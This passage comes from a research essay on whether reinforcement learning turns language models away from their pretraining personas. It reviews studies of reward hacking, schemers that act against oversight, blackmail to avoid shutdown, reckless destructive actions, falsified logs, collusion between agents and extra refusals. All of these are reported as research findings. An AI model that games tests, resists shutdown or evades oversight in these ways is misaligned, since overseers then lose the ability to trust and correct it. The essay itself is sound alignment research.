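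This failure is a problem for a simple version of the selection view, in which a model's stated beliefs about a character determine what it infers from that character's acts. A more careful version can explain it. Models learn to associate cheating with bad character from an enormous amount of pretraining text, and 200 million tokens of synthetic documents may be too few to undo that association. Jose and Stastny think their documents may even have strengthened it.

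Another of their experiments supports that account. They trained Llama on documents saying that reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge acts by their results. This model gave many more such answers after learning to hack, but neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. The documents could create a new link between hacking and another trait, and reinforcement learning then activated that link. A drive toward the score would not by itself explain why cheating on programming tests shifted the model's ethical answers in the direction the documents described. But the study used one model and one set of tasks, so other models may respond differently.

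### Several motives behind one act

The behavioral selection model explains why cheating in training says so little about motive. It asks which cognitive patterns, meaning internal processes that drive behavior, act during training in ways that cause training to keep them. The patterns that do this best are the ones most likely to influence the deployed model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, by one of its originators, describes three possibilities:

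- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or continued influence through deployment, for its own sake.
- A schemer wants the same things as a means to long-term power.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as hardcoding test cases or flattering the user.

All of them would cheat whenever training rewards it, so we can't tell them apart by their reward. They would behave differently in other situations. The table below shows, in simplified form, how each would likely behave. It uses a pure score-seeker as the fitness-seeker and adds the cheating character from the selection view.

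| Situation | Score-seeker | Schemer | Kludge | Cheating character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training rewards cheating | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
| The task has an unfamiliar scoring rule | Works out the rule and exploits it | Does what keeps it in use | Tries old tricks, which may fail | Looks for a shortcut |
| Honest work and cheating score the same | Has no preference | Chooses whatever looks safer | Uses an old trick if one fits | Tends to cheat |
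| The model believes nobody will grade the task | Has no reason to cheat | May act against oversight | Uses old tricks anyway | Still cuts corners |

The kludge fits neither reading in its simple form, because it has no general desire for a high score and its tricks need not belong to one recognizable personality. A model that exploits familiar programming tests but misses an obvious loophole in an unfamiliar game would look more like a kludge than a score-seeker. It would also be less dangerous, because a collection of old tricks is unlikely to produce a competent plan for a situation unlike any in training.

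The essay acknowledges that the model leaves out important influences. For example, an AI that reflects on its aims may change them, and the model's originator thinks this might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. The model also doesn't explain which of several equally rewarded motives training will reinforce first. The starting-point view gives part of the answer, since pretraining affects which motive is active when a language model first discovers a rewarded action.

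Evans combines parts of both readings. According to Qureshi's summary, he guesses that most sophisticated agency in language models works through personas, not through a hidden alien agent. But he thinks reward hacking may show that some motivation to maximize reward is not fully integrated into the Assistant. If so, a model could be sincerely considerate in conversation and still tamper with a test to get a high score.

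Anthropic describes something like this in Claude Mythos Preview. The company calls it the best-aligned model it had released, but says it sometimes took concerning actions when something blocked it from finishing a task. Monitoring during training found no clear cases of deceptive or very surprising actions, except ones roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. This is compatible with Evans's position, but an overeager employee who bends rules to finish a job would behave much the same way. Wanting to finish the job is also different from wanting the score, though most training tasks reward both.

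### Observations that would separate the readings

Several of the most striking measurements do little to settle the question. A high rate of cheating is consistent with every motive in the table. Frequent talk of graders could come from a model acting like a nervous candidate as well as from one seeking a high score, and a model that says it wants reward may have learned to say so from fiction about AI. *From personas to intentions* similarly argues that research on personas mostly describes behavior and rarely looks for evidence that could distinguish between competing motives.

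The spread of reward hacking to behavior that earns no score is more informative, and it favors a learned character. The experiment with consequentialist answers also favors a character, because the documents determined which other trait came with the hacking. The o3 results somewhat favor a new drive, since attention to scoring grew across very different tasks without a misaligned persona. But they come from a run with little successful hacking, whereas the studies of spread used models deliberately trained to hack. A learned character and a new drive may therefore be different effects of training rather than rival explanations of the same effect.

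A better test would change the scoring rule after training. Researchers could train a coding agent until it regularly exploits faulty tests, then give it tasks whose instructions say that leaving the tests untouched earns extra points. A score-seeker should stop exploiting the tests at once. A cheating character might also follow the new rule if cheating meant a lower score, so the researchers would also need tasks in which honest work and cheating earned the same score. They could then add unscored choices, such as whether to admit a mistake to a colleague, and compare the results with the same model's results from before it learned to cheat.

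If the agent's behavior changed whenever the scoring did, but its unscored choices stayed the same, a drive toward the score would be the better explanation. A cheating character would better explain an agent that kept cheating when it gained nothing and also became less candid with colleagues. The hardest condition to arrange would be a task that the agent believes nobody will grade, because a model that often suspects hidden tests may behave as if it is being scored even with no visible grader.

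## Does the trained model still use the persona representations of pretraining?

The remaining sense of leaving pretraining is that reinforcement learning builds machinery that pretraining did not build for simulating characters. Researchers can test for this by looking inside the model for a learned character or a new drive, since behavior alone may not distinguish them. Two coding agents might tamper with tests equally often, one through the same internal activity that represents a cheating character in a novel, and the other through circuitry that formed during reinforcement learning to predict the grader.

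### How researchers compare models

At each token, every layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. A concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many of these numbers, so reading them one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

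Here $x$ is the list of numbers, $b$ is a constant, $d_f$ is the pattern for feature $f$, and $z_f$ is how active that feature is. A dictionary might hold 12,288 features and allow only 32 to be active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the text on which it is most active. They can test what it does by steering, which means adding its pattern to the model's activity and seeing how the output changes.

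Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one does not correspond to feature 500 in the other. To compare a model before and after training, researchers therefore apply one autoencoder's dictionary of features to both versions. If a dictionary learned from the pretrained model also reconstructs the later model's activity well, the later model is mostly using old features. To find new features, researchers can learn a dictionary from both versions and look for features active only in the later one.

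### Evidence of reuse

Marks and colleagues collect evidence that post-trained models reuse representations learned in pretraining. Dictionaries learned from a pretrained model typically transfer well to its post-trained version. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are strongly active on pretraining text in which people show those traits, and injecting them made the Assistant show the same traits. Features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are also often active when a model talks with users.

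Other studies connect such features to changes in character:

- Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the algebra experiments, studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. A "toxic persona" feature had become more active in them. Steering with it strengthened or suppressed the misalignment. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.
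- Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activity, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can all shift a model along them. The vector for evil breaks down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.
- Lu and colleagues (2025) identified an Assistant Axis, a direction that appears to encode a model's identity as an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. Steering a model the other way makes it seem to forget that it is an AI assistant, and emotional conversations can also move it away from that extreme. The axis already exists in the pretrained versions of these models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

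The persona vectors are the most direct evidence for the selection view, because the same directions account for changes caused by prompting and by training. A prompt can only bring out a character the model can already write. If training moves the model along the same direction, it is probably also bringing out a character the model could already write.

But a model can reuse features from pretraining without keeping a character from pretraining, as the comparison with forelimbs showed. A swindler and a fraud investigator both need a concept of deception, but they use it for opposite purposes. Reinforcement learning could leave every feature in place and change only which features lead to which actions. It could also push a model further along an existing direction than any character in the pretraining text. If those characters scored between −3 and +3 on some trait, a trained model could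 score +9. In the models that Lu and colleagues studied, the Assistant is near human professionals on the Assistant Axis, which suggests that this has not happened on that axis.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of the model's internals indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. As with the similar behavior of Claude Mythos Preview, the model may simply resemble an overeager employee. Or the concept of wrongdoing may have survived reinforcement learning but now restrain the model less than it did before. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure how strongly the concept restrained such actions before and after that training.

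### Features that seem to be new

Post-trained models also have features that the pretrained models lack, but these made up less than 1 percent of all features in the models that Minder and colleagues (2025) compared. According to Marks and colleagues, such features often relate to refusals, responses to false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate the user's turns from the Assistant's.

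Even one percent of a dictionary of 12,288 features is about 120, and a single feature that controls refusals could affect a model's character more than hundreds that track punctuation. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the new features extend the Assistant persona or represent something learned from scratch. A refusal feature could easily extend the persona, since people also turn down requests.

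*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning built reasoning behaviors the base model lacked. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO for 58 steps and a KL coefficient of 0.001. They learned a dictionary of 24,576 features from the final model and applied it to 29 checkpoints. Thirteen features associated with reasoning started near zero and rose steadily. One was active on the phrase "The final answer is", another on openings such as "Identify the condition", and a third on "we can write" before a new equation.

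The evidence does not establish that conclusion. The researchers tracked a score that compares a feature's share of activity on reasoning words with its share on other words. A feature that is equally active on both can score near zero, so a rising score may mean that an existing feature became more specialized. The earliest checkpoint was also taken after two steps of training, not before training began. Phrases such as "we can write" are common in mathematical writing, so a model pretrained on mathematics has surely learned to represent them. A simple check would be to give the base model text written by the trained model and see whether the 13 features become active.

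In the same study, hard problems produced the most features that appeared new. Training on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts brought out 35 features that did not rise in the same way with easier problems, while easy problems brought out 5 such features and medium ones 4. However, the model trained on the hard problems averaged 31.9 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.9 percent for the base model and 37.6 percent for a model trained on all the problems. Many of the patterns that training on hard problems reinforced were superficial, such as filler words and the letters that label points in geometry.

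When correct answers are rare, training can reinforce poor reasoning. In one run on a single hard geometry problem, the reward reinforced answers that gave the right number with no working. The model's average response shrank from about 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on a separate set of competition problems fell from 65.0 to 48.4 percent. Training clearly changed the model's behavior, but human characters can also give answers without showing their work, so this change doesn't show that the model left the personas learned in pretraining.

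### One dictionary for a whole run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, designed a method to track features through training. They learned a single dictionary from the combined activity of a starting model and its reinforcement learning checkpoints, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned as an assistant. They followed it for 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics.

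The features changed gradually, and most of the change was in about ten of them. The change was also concentrated near the output, and the largest shift in any feature was more than four times as big in a late layer as in an early one. The features that became more active mostly represented arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while those that became less active represented the people, objects and units in the problems, along with connecting text.

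Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the starting model without training it. They scored answers in two ways, because the reward had required answers in a particular format.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
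| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the effect of training within the margin of error, and most of that effect was better formatting. Before training, the model could often solve the problems but didn't present the answers in a way that earned reward. This is good evidence that training reused what the model learned in pretraining, though the change was fairly shallow.

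Training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate had a larger effect, raising accuracy in any format from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Removing a group of features that the model needs for arithmetic lowered the trained model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added.

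The reason seems to be timing. The trained model keeps the arithmetic features active while it works through a problem, but in the starting model their activity fades. Reinforcement learning changed how the model used its features over the course of an answer, and steering with a fixed pattern couldn't reproduce that change. A dictionary can show that two models have the same features and still miss this kind of difference. A disposition to keep the grader in mind throughout a long task could develop in the same way, without any new feature.

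Du and colleagues also examined 29 grade-school problems that another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Like other pass@k results, this shows what the model could already write but gives little evidence about the mechanism. The problems were never far beyond the starting model, which was right in 23.5 percent of single attempts on them. With only 29 problems, the true share of such problems that it could not solve within 64 attempts could also be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The abstract mentions a synthetic test of whether reinforcement learning can create truly new features, but the paper reports no results from it.

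### Two checks on behavior

Behavior can also suggest that training has changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's turns. In the clearest case, the coin-flip experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike its base model, favored the Assistant's preferred result even when writing the user's message.

Marks and colleagues mention a third explanation besides a preference in the underlying model and a leak of the Assistant's traits into other text, which is that training may have taught the model to expect stories in which events go the Assistant's way. The Assistant Axis could be used to test for the leak. If the Assistant's traits are affecting the user's message, the model's activity should move toward the Assistant's end of the axis as it writes the result, and steering it away should bring the odds back toward 50 percent. If the preference persisted, it would probably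 have some other source.

The other check is whether a trained model still responds when someone asks it to play a character. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gave models 16 personas, including scientific experts, people with various levels of education and people in various jobs. The researchers trained several copies of one starting model on grade-school mathematics and tested them on harder competition problems and a separate role-playing benchmark.

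| Further training | Accuracy with worst persona | Accuracy with best persona | Gap in points | Role-play consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 17.4 | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.3% | 37.2% | 6.9 | 2.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.0% | 49.6% | 15.6 | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with varied persona prompts | 41.0% | 48.6% | 7.6 | 3.41 |

Reinforcement learning made accuracy depend slightly less on the persona and made role-playing slightly less consistent. Oh and colleagues explain that training favors styles that tend to produce correct answers, so a style that suits a kindergartener becomes less likely. On this account, the model still selects among styles it already had, and training only changes their weights.

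Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the gap more than outcome-based training did and harmed role-playing much more, so the results don't show that outcome-based training is especially damaging to personas. Oh and colleagues also compared publicly released models and found that the ones trained with verifiable rewards were less sensitive to personas, but the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

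In the last row, which matters most for the dispute, the researchers kept the same kind of reward but added a randomly chosen persona to each training problem. Role-playing then became more consistent than it had been at the start. It should not have improved if outcome rewards destroyed the mechanisms for simulating characters. Role-playing may have weakened after ordinary reinforcement learning just because the model was never asked to play anyone during that training.

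### What the tools can miss

Tools for studying features find those learned in pretraining more easily than new ones. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reused features may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence look too favorable to their theory. They compare this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest.

The bias could be large. Suppose a trained model has 1,000 reused features and 100 new ones, and researchers can interpret 60 percent of the reused features but only 10 percent of the new ones. They would then interpret 600 reused features and 10 new ones. New features would seem to make up less than 2 percent of the total, when the true share is 9 percent.

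A dictionary learned only from the base model makes this worse, because it has no entry for a pattern that formed later and can only represent it as a mixture of old ones or leave it out. Learning the dictionary from both models helps, but the one Du and colleagues used still left about 52 percent of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and a new mechanism could be in that part. Their main measurements also came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer, so changes that develop during a long chain of thought would be hard to see. Different kinds of autoencoder gave only partly matching results for which patterns had grown stronger, so whether a feature counts as new depends to some extent on the tool.

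The other main limitation is the size and length of the experiments. The two studies that followed features through reinforcement learning mainly used models with 1.5 billion parameters and trained them on mathematics for between 58 and a few thousand steps. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a far larger model, for 10,400 steps. The best evidence about personas comes from larger models, but much of it concerns fine-tuning on written examples. Neither kind of study shows what happens to persona features when a capable agent learns from outcomes over months of computing time.

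### What a decisive comparison would look like

A better study would follow one large model from the end of pretraining through a long reinforcement learning run on agent tasks, saving checkpoints throughout. Researchers would learn one dictionary from all the checkpoints, including the base model, and report how much of each checkpoint's activity the dictionary left unexplained. They would also run every checkpoint on the same text. Otherwise, a feature could seem new only because the base model rarely writes the kind of text that activates it.

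Some new features would appear in any model that kept learning. As a control, the researchers could train a second copy of the base model on additional ordinary text until its weights had changed by a similar amount. A count of new features would mean much more if reinforcement learning produced many more than the control did.

The most informative measurements would test how the features affect the model. At each checkpoint, researchers could steer the model toward honesty with a direction found in the base model and record how often the steered model tries to tamper with tests. They could also remove the features that formed during reinforcement learning and see whether the model loses skills, makes different choices, or both.

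| Test on a late checkpoint | If a pretrained character still guides the agent | If new machinery guides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steer toward honesty with the base model's direction | Tampering falls about as much as at early checkpoints | Tampering barely changes |
| Remove features that formed during training | Some skills decline, but the agent tries to tamper about as often | The agent tries to tamper much more or much less often |
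| Tell the agent that a different grader will score the task | Persona features predict any change in its choices | New features that track the grader predict the change |

Steering toward honesty could still work in conversation but fail in coding tasks, which would fit Evans's suggestion that a drive for reward may exist alongside the Assistant without being fully part of it. The researchers would therefore need to run the tests in both settings and check that the steering hadn't simply made the agent worse at programming.

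Outsiders can't run this study on the largest commercial models because they don't have the base models or the intermediate checkpoints. Developers have both, and some of the necessary tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activity on transcripts from reinforcement learning. Running the same measurements on the base model, with the same transcripts, would provide the missing baseline.

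## What each view implies for alignment work in pretraining

Developers can't wait for a decisive study before planning their next model. A company with a fixed amount of staff and computing time for making that model behave well could add pretraining documents that show AI characters behaving well, which is one form of alignment pretraining. It could also use those resources to close loopholes in its reinforcement learning tasks, improve its graders or strengthen its anchors. The selection and starting-point views both support adding the documents, though for different reasons, while the departure view supports the other measures. Each recommendation depends on a prediction that could be false.

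| View | Where extra effort should go | Result that would refute this advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Documents about well-behaved AI characters, because they directly change who the Assistant is | The documents change behavior only in the kinds of situations they describe |
| Starting-point | The same documents, because they decide which motives are active when reinforcement learning begins | Models trained on opposite documents end up with the same motives, although reward never favored either |
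| Departure | Rewards, environments and anchors, because the documents' effect fades as training lengthens | The models stay equally far apart throughout a very long run, even when misconduct earned more reward |

The test proposed earlier could check these predictions. It trains two copies of a model on contrasting stories, then applies the same reinforcement learning to both. Published experiments cover parts of this test, but they differ greatly in what training the models received after the documents.

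### Documents with no reinforcement learning afterward

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They had other language models write nearly 15 million documents, such as news articles, research papers and movie summaries, about 2,671 scenarios. Each document showed an AI choosing either a good or a bad action and explained why it had rejected the other. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text for models that received them throughout. Other models received about a tenth as much, either during midtraining or at the very end. The researchers also trained a model on text with most discussion of AI filtered out.

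The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers asked the questions before and after further training. This training combined supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations with preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. Both included safety examples, but neither used reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action in the scenarios the documents covered.

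| Text about AI | Before later training | After, when told it is an AI assistant | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad AIs, at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
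| Good AIs, in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Good AIs, at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

The good documents kept most of their benefit after the later training. When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, using them throughout lowered the rate of bad choices by 35.5 points before the later training and 28.6 points after it, compared with ordinary text. Surprisingly, a model trained on bad documents throughout also ended up behaving better than one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target.

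The gap between good and bad documents at the very end of training shrank from 72.6 to 33.1 points without any reinforcement learning. The departure view predicts that the documents' effect will fade, but fading alone doesn't show that outcome rewards are responsible. A fair test would need a control model that received a similar amount of other training.

The effect extended beyond the exact scenarios in the documents. On 1,503 questions from a textbook that the researchers had not used to write the documents, including good documents throughout pretraining lowered the rate from 39.6 to 5.9 percent before later training. But these questions had the same format and concerned similar dangers. On a personality test, the good documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but barely changed broader traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. They also did not prevent emergent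 misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on narrow bad behavior. The documents therefore seem to have changed the models' predictions of what an AI would do in a dilemma more than they changed the AI's whole character.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how earlier documents can determine what later training teaches. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, each on documents about a different model spec, a written description of how a model should behave. One spec attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other attributed the same preferences to a fondness for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper items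 in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The cheese conversations fitted both explanations equally well, so they couldn't have caused the difference. This is the result to expect under the starting-point view when later training doesn't distinguish between two motives. However, the later training was supervised fine-tuning on written examples, so each model learned from the same sentences. Under reinforcement learning, the models would have learned from their own attempts, and a difference in motive might have grown or disappeared.

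The researchers then tested the method in scenarios where a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent this. Training on documents about a relevant spec, then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. The documents alone and the fine-tuning alone were each much less effective than the two together. Li and colleagues report no reinforcement learning after the training on documents in these experiments.

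### Documents followed by training on mathematics and code

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closest to the test the dispute requires. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one on 230,000 of the good documents written for Tice and colleagues' study, about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of bad documents, and the third on neither. It then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. It left out safety training, which could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

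OpenAI says this imitates its production pipeline and that the models scored as expected for their size and training compute. Its description of the setup doesn't include the number of reinforcement learning steps, so the result is hard to compare with runs such as DeepSeek's.

On the two-choice questions, the models still ranked as the documents would suggest, with good documents best, no documents in the middle and bad documents worst. But the differences were smaller than in the original study, and they were smaller again on the textbook questions. They mostly disappeared when the test looked less like the documents:

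- On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on good and bad documents behaved about equally well. Good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, while bad documents did better on a test of concern for long-term human well-being.
- On tests of agents, which included hidden rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks, the three models had similar average scores. The good documents helped on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with another agent, but that model did worst on one that required checking a long document.

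The documents had little effect outside the situations they described, which is evidence against the selection view's advice to rely on such documents but doesn't necessarily refute the view itself. A model may learn that the AI monitor in a story about a data center tells the truth without learning that the Assistant is the same sort of character. Or the documents might have changed the Assistant, and reinforcement learning then erased the change. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the gap on the agent tests just before reinforcement learning and at several points during it.

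Models trained on either set of documents did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained without them. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made AI alignment more prominent to the models, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If so, a developer who compared documents about well-behaved AI only with no documents could mistake this effect for an improvement in character. The models might also have become better at recognizing tests, and OpenAI says future work should check this.

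Behavior improved over the course of reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, even though the training contained no safety tasks. OpenAI concludes that outside the situations closest to the documents, additional reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents did. This supports the departure view's claim that reinforcement learning is the more influential stage, but it counts against a simple version of that view because the influence in these tests was mostly good. Behavior may have improved because a more capable model better understands what a careful answer requires, or because the model learned a diligence that also helps in conversation.

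### Documents followed by training for good conduct

Anthropic got a more encouraging result with different documents and a different kind of reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. It concluded that the safety training, almost all of it chat, had not taught Claude how to behave as an agent with tools, so in that unfamiliar role the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

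Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a version for general readers, likewise attributes the behavior largely to the pretrained model rather than to mistaken rewards, which is a selection view of the failure. The evidence against mistaken rewards is less complete. The reinforcement learning experiment that Kutasov and colleagues use to rule them out contained only tasks that target harmlessness, so it can't show whether the programming and other capability tasks in Claude 4's original training contributed.

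The researchers trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that follow it. Many of the stories narrated the AI's reasons and feelings during ordinary difficult conversations, and they were not specifically about blackmail. After a little fine-tuning on general conversations, the best combination lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The rate was still falling when the documents reached about 350 million tokens.

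To test whether the improvement lasted, the researchers prepared four versions of a model in the class of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku. One received only general fine-tuning, while the other three were also trained on the constitution documents and then on different kinds of conversations. All four then went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and behavior continued to improve.

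This shows that the documents' effect can survive reinforcement learning, but here the training rewarded the same conduct that the documents encouraged. The departure view predicts trouble when the reward does not depend on good conduct or favors misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

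The study also found that the model's answers matched the constitution to a different degree when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what "you" believed. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn facts about a character from documents without fully treating that character as itself, which may help explain OpenAI's weak results.

The two companies' results are compatible because their experiments differed in several ways. OpenAI used about as many tokens as Anthropic's larger document sets, so quantity probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Anthropic's documents described the model's own intended character in detail, while OpenAI's described unrelated AIs in particular dilemmas. Anthropic also rewarded harmless conduct afterward, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers. Exchanging the document sets between the two pipelines would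 show whether the documents or the rewards mattered more.

### Rewarding good character directly

A developer that accepts the departure view can also use reinforcement learning to build the character it wants. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in areas such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for judging the response. In one, a user can't find a medical study that the model cited earlier and asks the model to confirm it. A good response retracts the claim.

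These conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was the standard mixture. A comparison model received only the standard mixture and used the same amount of compute. Neither model was first trained on synthetic documents to bring out the desired behavior, so the experiment tested rewards alone.

The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its scores rose by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and fell by a statistically significant amount on 3. In another run, the added 5 percent consisted only of health conversations, none of which involved programming. That model's score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks still rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

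The spread of good conduct from health advice to programming resembles emergent misalignment in reverse. It fits the selection view well, since someone who admits uncertainty to a patient may also be less likely to falsify a test result. But the effect depended on the reward. Scores improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests with the original reward, and on none when the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. So the selection view may be right about why good conduct spreads, while the departure view is right that developers should work on rewards.

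One drawback was that the model refused more requests, with refusals on everyday conversations rising from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. The extra refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when counting only cases that neither model had refused.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested how well the behavior persisted in two ways:

- They told the models to act as a harmful medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336.
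- They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, a model that had received no reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points, while the model rewarded for good traits lost only 0.08.

The fine-tuning comparison can't show that the good traits caused the resistance, since any long reinforcement learning run might make a model harder to change. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that if reinforcement learning can entrench a good persona, it could also entrench a bad one. Neither test included further outcome-based reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the traits would survive another long run on programming tasks with loopholes.

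### When to use the documents

Adding documents late in pretraining takes much less compute than starting again. Each of Tice and colleagues' full pretraining runs took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The final-stage version added 1 billion tokens to 550 billion. Half of the added tokens came from synthetic documents and the rest were replayed from earlier data. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, that extra training would take about 36 chip-hours. A developer could try many sets of documents with the compute needed for one new pretraining run.

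Late documents also had the largest immediate effect, but that effect may be less durable. During later training, the rate of bad choices rose by 13.5 points in the model trained on good documents at the very end and by 3.2 points in the model trained on them throughout. The final rates were close, at 14.4 and 12.4 percent, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. Still, the difference is some reason to test early documents in longer runs, as OpenAI also suggests.

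Developers could train on the documents again between rounds of reinforcement learning. Suppose the documents lower misconduct by 30 points, and each round erases half of the remaining effect. If the developer used them only at the start, the reduction would be about 0.5 points after six rounds. If the developer used them before every round and they restored the full effect each time, the reduction after the sixth round would be 15 points. Repetition could also affect which motives the model explores in the next round, so it might do more than restore the lost effect.

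None of these studies tested repetition, and its benefits could be smaller than this calculation suggests. Training on documents might weaken skills that the model had just learned. If the tasks kept rewarding cheating, alternating them with documents about honest AIs might teach the model to describe itself as honest while continuing to cheat. In Jose and Stastny's experiment with documents that praised reward hacking, the model learned the intended description but became more misaligned.

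Mixing character training into reinforcement learning avoids long stretches without it. The 5 percent of trait conversations was one example. Another was an Anthropic experiment that added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to harmlessness tasks. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior on the agent tests improved faster. Byrnes worries that character training will lose its effect as a model moves away from human text. These results partly address that worry, since the training continues while the model changes, but not his objection that strong optimization could produce responses that merely satisfy the judge.

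### Small models and light training

The obvious objection to the more optimistic studies is that we can't generalize from small models and light later training to the largest and most advanced training runs. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for realistic agent tasks, and their later training included none of the reasoning-focused reinforcement learning that large developers now use. Li and colleagues used larger models but stopped at supervised fine-tuning. The documents' effect might not last through months of outcome-based training, even if it lasts through a few billion tokens of conversation.

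Tice and colleagues accept that this question is open. They trained many smaller models instead of a few capable ones, which let them compare different kinds of text. They also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that models tend to revert to behavior learned in pretraining and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. That is a reason to expect pretrained behavior to persist more in large models, but large models also receive far more reinforcement learning, and the finding doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

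They add that good documents could help even if later training eventually made every model score the same. A model that starts with bad aims might learn to hide them during training to protect them, and starting with better aims could reduce that risk. This argument is compatible with OpenAI's results, but none of these studies tested it.

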